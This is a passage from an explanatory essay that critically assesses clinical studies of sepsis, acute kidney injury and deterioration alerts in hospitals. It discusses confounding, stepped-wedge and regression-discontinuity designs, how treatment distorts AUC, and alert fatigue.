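| Typical signs (600 patients) | 48 of 480 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| Unclear signs (400 patients) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All patients | 88 of 680 (12.94%) | 52 of 320 (16.25%) |

Overall mortality is 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation only because doctors confirm more of the easy cases. Confounding by indication usually makes a treatment look worse than it is, but here it makes confirmation look better than it is.

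Adams and colleagues' adjustment can remove this kind of bias for characteristics that appear in the medical record, such as age, other illnesses and test results. It can't correct for how ill a patient looked to the doctor or how busy the staff were, unless something in the record reflects it. The remaining bias could make the estimated benefit too high or too low. For example, if doctors confirmed alerts fastest for the patients who looked closest to death, the true benefit would be larger than 3.3 points.

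Even a perfectly adjusted comparison would estimate the effect of confirming an alert promptly, not the effect of installing TREWS. Some doctors who confirmed an alert within three hours would have recognised sepsis just as quickly without it. To find out what TREWS added, researchers would need a comparison group of similar patients whose doctors received no alerts.

### COMPOSER before and after

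In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours, in two emergency departments in San Diego. They compared patients whose doctors received its alerts with patients from a different period, whose doctors had no alert. COMPOSER's AUC in emergency departments was about 0.94. Its threshold was set to catch 80% of cases, and in earlier work about 20% of alerts at that threshold were correct. To reduce false alarms, COMPOSER makes no prediction when a patient's data look too unfamiliar.

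The alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart. Each nurse received only 1.65 alerts a month on average, and in more than half of cases the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately.

The study included 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. A statistical model predicted that mortality in the later period would have been 11.4% without the alert, so Boussina and colleagues estimate a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths.

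Less than half of that reduction is a fall in observed mortality. The other 1.1 points come from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Some rise was reasonable to expect, because the alert ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But the earlier data covered fewer than two full winters, both during the COVID-19 pandemic. Boussina and colleagues adjusted for COVID-19 infection, age, illness severity and the number of emergency patients, but they had no comparison hospital without the alert during the same months.

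Staff had also spent about six months preparing for the launch, with surveys and training sessions. That preparation could have improved sepsis care even if the predictions were useless. Adherence to the recommended sepsis treatments rose at both hospitals, but mortality fell significantly at only one.

The alert may also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis. The study's definition required a blood culture, at least four days of intravenous antibiotics and signs of organ damage. If an alert led doctors to test and treat milder cases, more of those patients would meet the definition, and average mortality would fall even if the alert saved no lives. The number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. In the extreme case where all the additional patients were mild cases who survived, mortality among the others would have been about 10.5%, slightly higher than before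 the launch. Winter could also explain the increase in patients, and their average severity hardly changed, so this explanation probably accounts for at most part of the result.

Boussina and colleagues suggest faster antibiotics as a mechanism. Patients received them about 20 hours sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor than when the nurse closed the alert without answering. But antibiotics also came about 13 hours sooner when the nurse answered that no infection was suspected, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. That answer gives a doctor no reason to hurry, so differences between the patients must explain at least some of these gaps.

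### Switching wards on in random order

In the SCREEN trial, by Arabi and colleagues, five hospitals in Saudi Arabia divided 45 wards into nine groups. At first, no ward showed the alert. The groups then switched it on one after another, in random order, until all the wards were using it. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, suits hospitals that intend to introduce a system everywhere, and it lets researchers compare wards with and without the alert at the same time.

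The alert followed qSOFA, a bedside score, and used no machine learning. The score gives one point each for fast breathing (at least 22 breaths a minute), low blood pressure (systolic pressure of 100 or less) and an altered mental state. Two points within 12 hours triggered an alert. The software ran silently on wards that had not yet switched over. According to NEJM Journal Watch, each visible alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who had been trained and were expected to acknowledge it and document their response.

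An appraisal by Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 patients between October 2019 and July 2021. Within 90 days, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) had died in hospital with the alert and 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% interval 7% to 23%), equivalent to one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

The simple comparison and the adjusted one can disagree because wards used the alert mostly in the later months. Suppose there are two groups of wards and three periods, with equal numbers of patients in each. Mortality without the alert rises from 2.8% to 4.0% after the first period because a pandemic begins, and the alert reduces mortality by a fifth.

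| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of wards | Off: 2.8% | On: 3.2% | On: 3.2% |
| Second group of wards | Off: 2.8% | Off: 4.0% | On: 3.2% |

Comparing the two groups in period 2 shows the alert's true benefit. The overall averages don't show it, because mortality is 3.2% both with and without the alert. SCREEN's analysis used a larger version of the period 2 comparison, with ten periods and further adjustments.

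Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* objects that the benefit appears only after adjustment and is tiny in absolute terms. But the unadjusted comparison isn't a fair test of this alert, because the two groups of patients came largely from different stages of the pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. If the adjusted estimate is right, the alert saved about five lives per 1,000 admissions, which is a large effect for a pop-up message.

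The objection is stronger when applied to the adjustment itself. Random ordering makes the groups of wards similar on average, but with only 45 wards, chance differences can remain. If the pandemic affected some groups more than others, an analysis that assumes a shared trend could give the wrong answer. The hospitals also turned some wards into intensive care units, and the analysis excluded data from those periods.

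SCREEN provides direct evidence that the alert changed care. Among patients who triggered it, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they couldn't. Staff tested 14.2% of patients for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, when the alert was visible and 10.3% when it was hidden. These differences would probably have been larger without some mixing between the groups. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 12% of flagged patients in the group whose alerts were meant to be hidden, probably partly because patients moved to wards where the alert was visible.

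Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, but some other outcomes were worse. After adjustment, the alert was associated with 24% higher odds of an emergency resuscitation call, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment, and 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotics. Overtreatment could explain these results, as Sensible Medicine argues. So could pandemic effects that the adjustment missed, in which case the mortality estimate might be off for the same reason.

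### A crude rule with a trial

The four systems have very different kinds of evidence behind them.

| System | Detection | Study design | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | AUC 0.63; 33% of cases caught; 12% of alerts correct | Scores compared with past records | Effect not measured |
| TREWS | 82% of cases caught; about 25% of alerts correct | Promptly confirmed alerts compared with others | 18.7% lower with prompt confirmation |
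| COMPOSER | AUC 0.94; 80% of cases caught; about 20% of alerts correct | Before and after the launch | 17% lower than predicted |
| SCREEN's qSOFA rule | Two of three bedside signs | Randomised order of introduction | 15% lower after adjustment |

qSOFA, the rule with the strongest trial evidence, misses two-thirds of patients with severe sepsis in emergency departments, according to *Prehospital qSOFA Is Associated with 30-Day Mortality Within Emergency Department Triage Strata*. The SCREEN trial therefore suggests that an alert can be useful even if it misses most cases, provided that staff respond to it. The modest monitor that handed computer tasks to a much stronger model was useful for a similar reason.

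These results don't show that the simple rule is a better alert than COMPOSER or TREWS. SCREEN took place on general wards during a pandemic and alerted both nurses and doctors, while COMPOSER alerted nurses in emergency departments. A more accurate model might have saved more lives on the same Saudi wards. The similar mortality reductions in the table also don't show that accuracy is irrelevant, because the TREWS figure concerns a doctor's response to an alert, whereas the other two concern the introduction of an alert.

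The studies also counted different patients. The TREWS and COMPOSER mortality results cover only patients with sepsis, so they leave out any harm from false alarms to patients without it. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure such harm. SCREEN counted everyone admitted to the wards, including patients who never had sepsis, so its mortality result includes both the benefits of correct alerts and the harms of false ones.

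Researchers could compare the rule with COMPOSER by randomly assigning wards to one or the other while keeping the staff, training and expected response the same. This would reverse the design of Wang and colleagues' coding experiment, which kept the alarm the same and varied the response.

Some machine-learning alerts have limited evidence from trials. Boussina and colleagues describe a randomised trial of 142 patients by Shimabukuro and colleagues, in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. They also mention a small randomised project at one hospital, where patients whose care used the Epic score spent more days alive and out of hospital. The Epic result is another sign that a weak detector can help in the right setting, but a single small study could easily have overestimated the benefit.

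Most sepsis models are never tested for their effect on care. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* (González Garcés, Valencia García and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies from intensive care. The studies most often reported the AUC. They reported false alerts and workload inconsistently, and only a few examined the effect on care. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025) found that 34 systematic reviews of AI in intensive care also rarely considered clinical usefulness. The commentary *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* adds that few medical AI models have reached randomised trials, and even fewer have shown a meaningful benefit in them.

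Regulators don't necessarily require proof of better outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a risk tool with an AUC of 0.81 in external testing. Azamfirei and colleagues note that this result doesn't show that the tool speeds up treatment or improves survival.

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A detection score can also overstate how well a model detects sepsis. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures, lactate tests and antibiotics, and these orders enter the record that the model reads. A program that raised an alarm after every blood culture order would identify many sepsis patients, but only after their doctors had begun to suspect sepsis.

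University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's developers had defined the start of sepsis as the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. This seems to have inflated the first Epic model's AUC. Wong and colleagues excluded scores from after the intervention and obtained an AUC of 0.63. They also replaced Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

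Kamran and colleagues investigated the timing in 2024, using the records of 77,000 adults in the same Michigan health system. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the Epic model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when it was too late to alert their doctors.

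González Garcés and colleagues suspect a similar problem in other sepsis research. In several studies, the models relied on signs of organ failure that appeared around the official onset of sepsis, so they may have detected existing sepsis instead of predicting it. Evaluations of robot monitors had the same weakness when they gave credit for detecting failures that were already obvious. A fair test uses only predictions made before doctors acted.

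### Successful treatment looks like a false alarm

Once staff act on alerts, they change the outcomes that researchers use to score the model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment. An alert fires on 80 of them and on 90 of the other 900. Staff treat everyone with an alert, which prevents some of the 80 from deteriorating. Researchers then count an alert as a correct detection only if the patient deteriorated anyway.

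| Share of deteriorations prevented after an alert | Patients who deteriorate | Apparent detection rate | Apparent false-alarm rate | Apparent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Half | 60 | 67% | 14% | 0.76 |
| All | 20 | 0% | 17% | 0.41 |

For a yes-or-no alarm, the AUC is ½ × (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate). In the last row, the alert and treatment have prevented 80 deteriorations, and the only patients who still deteriorate are the 20 whom the alert missed. The measured detection rate is therefore zero, which makes the AUC worse than guessing. A hospital that judged the alert by its AUC after launch might switch it off, even though the AUC is low because the alert and treatment prevented so many deteriorations.

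A definition of sepsis that depends on treatment can also make a false alarm look correct. Under COMPOSER's definition, a patient without four days of intravenous antibiotics usually doesn't count as having sepsis. If a false alarm leads a doctor to order cultures and a long course of antibiotics for someone with mild organ trouble from another cause, that patient may meet the definition. Early treatment that prevents organ damage makes a correct alarm look false, because the patient never meets the definition.

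Successful treatment can make a sepsis model look less accurate, which makes it hard to monitor after launch. Boussina and colleagues check COMPOSER's detection rate and share of correct alerts every two weeks, and plan to retrain it if they fall too far. A fall could mean that the model no longer suits the hospital's patients, or that staff are preventing more of the cases it predicts. Retraining on the new records without allowing for treatment could teach the model that patients whom staff rescued were never at risk. It might then stop raising alerts for similar patients.

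### Harmful predictions that come true

Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) argue that an accurate model can cause harm and still look accurate. This happens when a prediction leads doctors to do something that makes the prediction come true.

Suppose a model assigns a poor prognosis to 100 of 200 critically ill patients. With full treatment, 60 of those 100 die, as do 20 of the other 100. The model is reasonably accurate, with an AUC of 0.71. After the hospital introduces it, doctors withhold treatment that seems futile from patients with a poor prognosis, although it would have saved some of them.

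| | Deaths, poor prognosis | Deaths, good prognosis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model's introduction | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |
| After the model's introduction | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.85 |

The model has caused 30 deaths, but its AUC has risen. Comparing the AUC before and after launch would not reveal the harm and might reassure the hospital.

Sepsis alerts usually lead to more treatment for high-risk patients, so an effective response normally makes the predictions less accurate. Harmful treatment, however, can make a wrong prediction look right. Suppose a false alarm leads to fluids or antibiotics that make the patient worse. If researchers score the alert by whether patients deteriorated, they will count the false alarm as correct. SCREEN's higher rates of *C. difficile* infection and kidney treatment make this possibility worth attention, although the trial can't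 establish that overtreatment caused them.

AUC can therefore rise after launch when predictions improve or when the alert causes new harm, and it can fall when predictions get worse or when care improves. Silent alerts, like those on SCREEN's control wards, help to distinguish these cases because they can't influence most of those patients' treatment. Doctors still treat the patients they recognise as ill, so silent alerts measure detection under ordinary care, not what would happen without treatment. Comparing randomly chosen silent and visible alerts avoids the problem of changing labels if the outcome is one such as death, which doesn't depend on whether anyone diagnosed sepsis.

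## Kidney-injury and deterioration alerts in hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It affects about 15% of hospital patients, often without symptoms, and staff document fewer than half of cases, according to Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*. Software can recognise it from routine blood tests for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times the lowest level of the past week, counts as kidney injury. Detecting it therefore only requires comparing two measurements, which is simpler than inferring sepsis from vague signs.

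Wilson and colleagues tested such an alert on 6,030 patients in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Only 11 of the patients were wrongly flagged as having kidney injury, because of laboratory errors. Software randomly assigned each patient to a visible alert or a silent one. The visible alert popped up whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record, and stopped for 48 hours once that clinician had agreed or disagreed with it. It linked to a menu of tests and scans but did not recommend a treatment.

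| | Visible alert | Silent alert |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury noted in the record | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Worse injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |

The alert slightly changed what staff recorded and ordered, but patients did no better. The 95% interval for the combined outcome in the last row runs from a 7% lower risk to a 13% higher one, so the trial rules out the 20% reduction the researchers had considered worthwhile.

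### Deaths in the non-teaching hospitals

The overall death rate was 8.9% in both groups, but results differed between hospitals. The teaching-hospital counts below are the totals minus the counts for the other hospitals.

| | Deaths with visible alert | Deaths with silent alert |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |

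In the non-teaching hospitals, patients with a visible alert were 1.82 times as likely to die as those in the comparison group (95% interval 1.22 to 2.72). Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced this figure to 1.58. The comparison group's death rate of 8.6% was the same as the rate among such patients at these hospitals in the two years before the trial, so the gap isn't explained by an unusually low death rate in that group.

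However, Wilson and colleagues divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, so some pair may well stand out by chance. The planned comparison of all six hospitals was borderline (p = 0.05), much weaker than the comparison between the two groups (p = 0.001). Even if the alert did harm patients in those two hospitals, the cause may have nothing to do with teaching.

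Wilson and colleagues could not find what caused the deaths. They tested whether extra fluids, which can overload a patient with failing kidneys, explained them, as well as the type of clinician who received the alert and the number of other alerts. None did. They suggest that the alert may have distracted staff from more important care or led them to give unnecessary treatment, or that smaller hospitals have fewer safeguards against mistakes such as a wrong drug dose. They describe these analyses as a source of hypotheses, but also conclude that they were wrong to assume the risk was minimal. The subgroup result can't establish that.

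### Attaching advice to the alert

In a 2025 talk summarised in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients* (2025), Wilson listed four situations in which an alert can't work: the clinician already knows about the problem, doesn't care about it, has no specific action to take, or takes an action that makes no difference. The first trial's alert gave clinicians little to act on, so the Yale group's next two trials added advice.

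*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) covered 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that may affect the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, a group of blood-pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The alert prompted clinicians to stop the drug. Within a day, they had stopped at least one of these drugs in 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% of those without it. The injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 23.1% of patients with the alert and 25.3% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

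A small change in treatment can produce only a small change in outcomes. If an alert affects patients only by making one treatment more common, then

alert's effect = (share treated with the alert − share treated without it) × average effect on the patients whose treatment changed.

The treatment here is stopping a drug, and the alert made that 5.2 percentage points more common. Even if stopping a drug always prevented the bad outcome, and the additional patients who stopped one had the average risk of about 25%, the alert would reduce bad outcomes by only 1.3 percentage points (5.2% × 25%). A trial of 5,060 patients can't reliably detect a difference that small, so its result is weak evidence about whether stopping the drugs helps.

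The same calculation casts doubt on the trial's most promising result. Among patients taking proton pump inhibitors, bad outcomes fell from 31% to 27% (p = 0.02), but the alert raised the share who stopped the drug only from 17% to 22%. Even if stopping the drug had prevented every bad outcome in that additional 5% of patients, it would explain at most about 1.6 of the 4 percentage points (5% × 31%). The researchers estimated that it explained only about 11% of the benefit. The rest may come from other changes in care or from chance.

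In the third trial, people wrote the advice instead of a computer generating it automatically. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) describes how a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each case within an hour of the alert and wrote recommendations for that patient, typically three. They did this for all 4,003 patients before a computer decided at random which recommendations to deliver. The researchers could therefore see how often clinicians took the recommended steps without receiving the advice.

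Clinicians carried out 33.8% of the delivered recommendations within a day and 24.3% of the undelivered ones. About seven in ten of the actions they took after receiving a recommendation would probably have happened anyway. The combined outcome was again no better, at 19.8% with the advice and 18.4% without it. The 95% interval for the difference was −1.1 to 3.8 percentage points, so any benefit is likely to be small.

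### Earlier warnings and fuller treatment

All three Yale trials began after the kidneys were injured, when it may be too late to do much. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) tried to act earlier. At a Chicago hospital, they used a machine-learning score to find 180 at-risk patients whose creatinine hadn't yet risen. They randomly assigned half to a kidney specialist, who examined each patient and spoke to the treating team within six hours.

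Relative to its starting level, creatinine peaked 0.08 mg/dL higher with early consultation than with usual care (standard error 0.07). This excludes the 0.35 mg/dL benefit the trial was designed to detect. Kidney injury followed in 42% of patients given early consultation and 36% of those given usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The threshold was low, partly to ease enrolment, and only 16 of the 180 patients were in the high-risk group, so the trial provides little evidence about the patients at greatest risk.

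Treating teams followed the specialists' advice less often after early consultations than after ordinary ones. This may be because patients in usual care saw a specialist about their kidneys only after an injury had appeared, when the need for action was obvious. Staff may therefore have less reason to act on an earlier alarm, even though it gives them more time.

Another approach is to combine the alert with a care bundle, a standard set of measures for every patient. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial of 2,208 adults in China, found that this led to more diagnoses and treatment but no better outcomes. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, a study in South America, found lower mortality, but it compared patients before and after the alert was introduced. More patients stayed in the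 mildest stage of injury afterwards, which could mean that the bundle worked or that the alert detected more of the milder cases.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury but also with more dialysis, and they were not associated with lower mortality.

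A bundle helps only if patients receive it. *Implementation of the kidney protection strategy in critically ill patients* reports that only 31% of 258 patients with moderate or severe kidney injury at five European centres received every recommended measure. These patients were already in intensive care and had a diagnosis, so they needed reliable treatment more than another alert.

Some patients may still benefit from a plain alert. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes the first randomised trial of kidney alerts, which found no overall benefit among about 2,400 patients in Pennsylvania. A later uplift analysis, which estimates who gains most from an intervention, pointed to older patients, women and people with low initial creatinine. Their injuries tend to develop slowly, so doctors could miss them more easily. The benefit is plausible, but a new trial would have to confirm it.

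### Nurses who screen the alerts

Deterioration alerts warn that a patient on an ordinary ward may soon need intensive care or die. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied one such system at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. The model had an AUC of 0.82. It triggered an alert when a patient's estimated risk of deterioration over the next 12 hours was at least 8%, so many of the flagged patients were in no immediate danger. At that threshold, it caught 49% of deteriorations.

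Staff on the ward did not see the alerts. The response had several steps:

1. A specially trained nurse working remotely reviewed the patient's record.
2. The remote nurse contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examined the patient and called the doctor.
3. The doctor could start a rescue plan, including a move to intensive care, or arrange a palliative care consultation.
4. The remote nurse kept checking that the hospital followed the procedure.

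The rapid-response nurses were on duty day and night and had no regular patients, so they didn't have to leave another patient to answer an alert.

The hospitals introduced the programme one after another between 2016 and 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to this response with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert but the programme was not yet running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% interval 10% to 22%). That is about three deaths avoided per 1,000 patients admitted to the wards.

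The order in which hospitals joined was mostly a practical decision, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. If the hospitals had simply been getting better at everything, deaths should also have fallen among patients who never reached the alert threshold, but their adjusted risk of death was only 3% lower (95% interval from 7% lower to 2% higher). This also suggests that the programme did not take care away from these patients.

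Escobar and colleagues could not find consistent changes in treatment that would explain the lower mortality, and they can't rule out a broader change in hospital culture. They also can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the response to its alerts, so a hospital that bought the model without hiring the nurses would have no reason to expect the same result. They cite a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues in which alerts went to a rapid-response team. Patients went home sooner, but transfers to intensive care and deaths did not change.

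### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

Randomised trials of these alert systems are rare. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (Rostam Niakan Kalhori, Haghi and colleagues, 2026) found only three among 43 studies. When a hospital won't randomise, researchers can use the alert threshold to measure the alerts' effect.

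A patient with a risk score of 64.9 is much like one with a score of 65.1, but if the threshold is 65, only the second gets an alert. A regression discontinuity design uses this accident. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to those above it, and measure the gap where the lines meet the threshold:

effect at the threshold = outcome rate just above it − outcome rate just below it.

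Suppose that, without alerts, the share of patients who need emergency care rises steadily from 20% at a score of 58 to 27% at 65 and 34% at 72. An alert at scores of 65 and above lowers each patient's risk by 10 points, so the rate climbs from 20% to 27% below the threshold and from 17% to 24% above it. If the scores are evenly spread, the averages on the two sides are 23.5% and 20.5%. Comparing these averages shows a benefit of only 3 points, because the patients with alerts were already sicker. Comparing patients just below and just above the threshold shows the true effect, a 10-point drop from 27% to 17%.

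In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) applied this design at Stanford Hospital. The hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. At a score of 65, the system alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were expected to meet briefly, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps.

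Among 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the alert threshold of 65, the alert reduced the share who had a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). Patients above and below the threshold were similar in age and other illnesses. The same analysis found no significant drop at 65 among patients whose doctors received no alerts, so the score itself is unlikely to explain the reduction.

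The size of the effect is very uncertain, and it was no longer statistically significant with windows wider than 9 points. The outcome also depends partly on staff decisions, because a nurse and doctor who have just discussed a patient may see no need to call the rapid-response team, even if the patient is no healthier. There was no visible effect on deaths in hospital (−0.4 points, interval −6.4 to 5.6).

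Using each patient's highest score is another complication, because the alert may affect later scores. A patient whose score would have reached 75 without treatment might peak at 66 with it. Gallo and colleagues expect this to hide some of the benefit, since it would put sicker patients just above the threshold. It could instead exaggerate the benefit if the scores of successfully treated patients stay near 65 while those of other patients rise above the range being analyzed. Patients near the threshold usually reached their highest score soon after their first alert, so the problem was probably small.

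The design measures the effect only for patients at the threshold. More than half of the patients who reached 65 had a highest score above 72, which is outside the window. Doctors may already recognise that these patients are in trouble, so the alert may add little. Patients with very low scores have little risk to reduce. Extending the fitted lines wouldn't test either possibility, because everyone far above the threshold gets an alert and no one far below it does.

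But a hospital needs to know the effect at the threshold to decide whether to move the threshold slightly. If alerts at 65 help patients enough to justify the staff's time, alerts at 64 probably do too. Moving the threshold in steps and repeating the analysis each time would show where the benefit ends.

The Epic index is a weak detector. When Stanford checked it before the launch, only about 20% of alerts at the threshold were correct, and the index found about 20% of deteriorations. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters and found that the Epic index did worse than NEWS, a simple score that nurses can calculate by hand. At its high-risk threshold, the Epic index typically gave one hour's warning, compared with eight for NEWS. The meeting may therefore have contributed more than the index to Stanford's result, and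 it might achieve more with a better index.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts, even important ones, because there are so many. Dismissing a needless alert takes a nurse a few seconds, but after dismissing fifty, the nurse may also dismiss an important one.

Redundant alerts are another cause, besides false alarms. Almost every alert in the first Yale trial was correct, but the software generated 226,316 of them for 6,030 patients, or about 38 per patient, including silent ones. For a typical patient, seven different clinicians triggered an alert by opening the record. Some of them must already have known about the injury from colleagues or an earlier alert.

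How often staff respond to alerts varies widely. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which nurses largely ignored an automated version of NEWS, and transfers to intensive care and deaths did not change. By contrast, Rostam Niakan Kalhori and colleagues cite a system that raised the share of high-scoring patients whom staff attended in time from 67% to 96%.

Wilson and colleagues checked whether their drug alert worked less well on clinicians who had already seen it many times, and found no significant change (p = 0.48). Clinicians may not have tired of the alert, or what they learned from it may have offset their fatigue.

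A trial that randomises patients can miss much of the harm from alert fatigue, because the same doctors treat patients with visible alerts and patients with silent ones. If the visible alerts make doctors careless about other warnings, both groups suffer and the comparison doesn't show it. Comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold has the same weakness. Comparing whole wards or hospitals with and without the alert would capture this harm, as long as the study also counts patients who never trigger an alert.

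### Thresholds set by staff workload

One way to limit alarm fatigue is to set the alert threshold according to how many alarms staff can handle. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, compared this approach with four statistical methods at a Korean hospital. Some of the researchers work for the company that developed the prediction model. The model's AUC was 0.895, which does not depend on the threshold. The table omits two of the statistical methods because their thresholds were the same, or nearly the same, as the one in the first row.

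| How they chose the threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 100 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between detection and false-alarm rates | 78.3% | 15.7% | 19.2 |
| Staff workload | 58.5% | 4.7% | 6.4 |
| Best F1 score, which balances the detection rate against the share of alarms that are correct | 19.4% | 0.3% | 0.7 |

With 700 patients on the wards, the first threshold would produce about 134 alarms a day and the second about 45. Jang and colleagues calculated the detection rates from individual readings, but this example assumes that they also hold for whole deteriorations. If staff have time for only 45 alarms a day, they can answer every alarm at the second threshold and reach 58.5% of deteriorating patients. At the first threshold, they can answer only a third of the alarms, so unless they can tell which ones matter, they will reach only about 26% of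 these patients, even though the monitor detects more of them.

The stricter threshold also shortened the average warning from 255 minutes before the event to 219. The researchers took their target of 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days from earlier studies and did not measure how staff responded, so another hospital might need a different limit. Kaiser's programme produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or about 3 per 100 patient-days, and Kaiser still hired nurses to screen them.

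A hospital can also vary its response with the score instead of relying on a single threshold. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes a system at two Australian hospitals in which a slightly raised score leads to more frequent checks, and only the highest scores trigger an immediate call to the emergency team. After a false alarm at the lower level, a nurse only has to take one extra set of measurements, which help show whether the patient needs a doctor.
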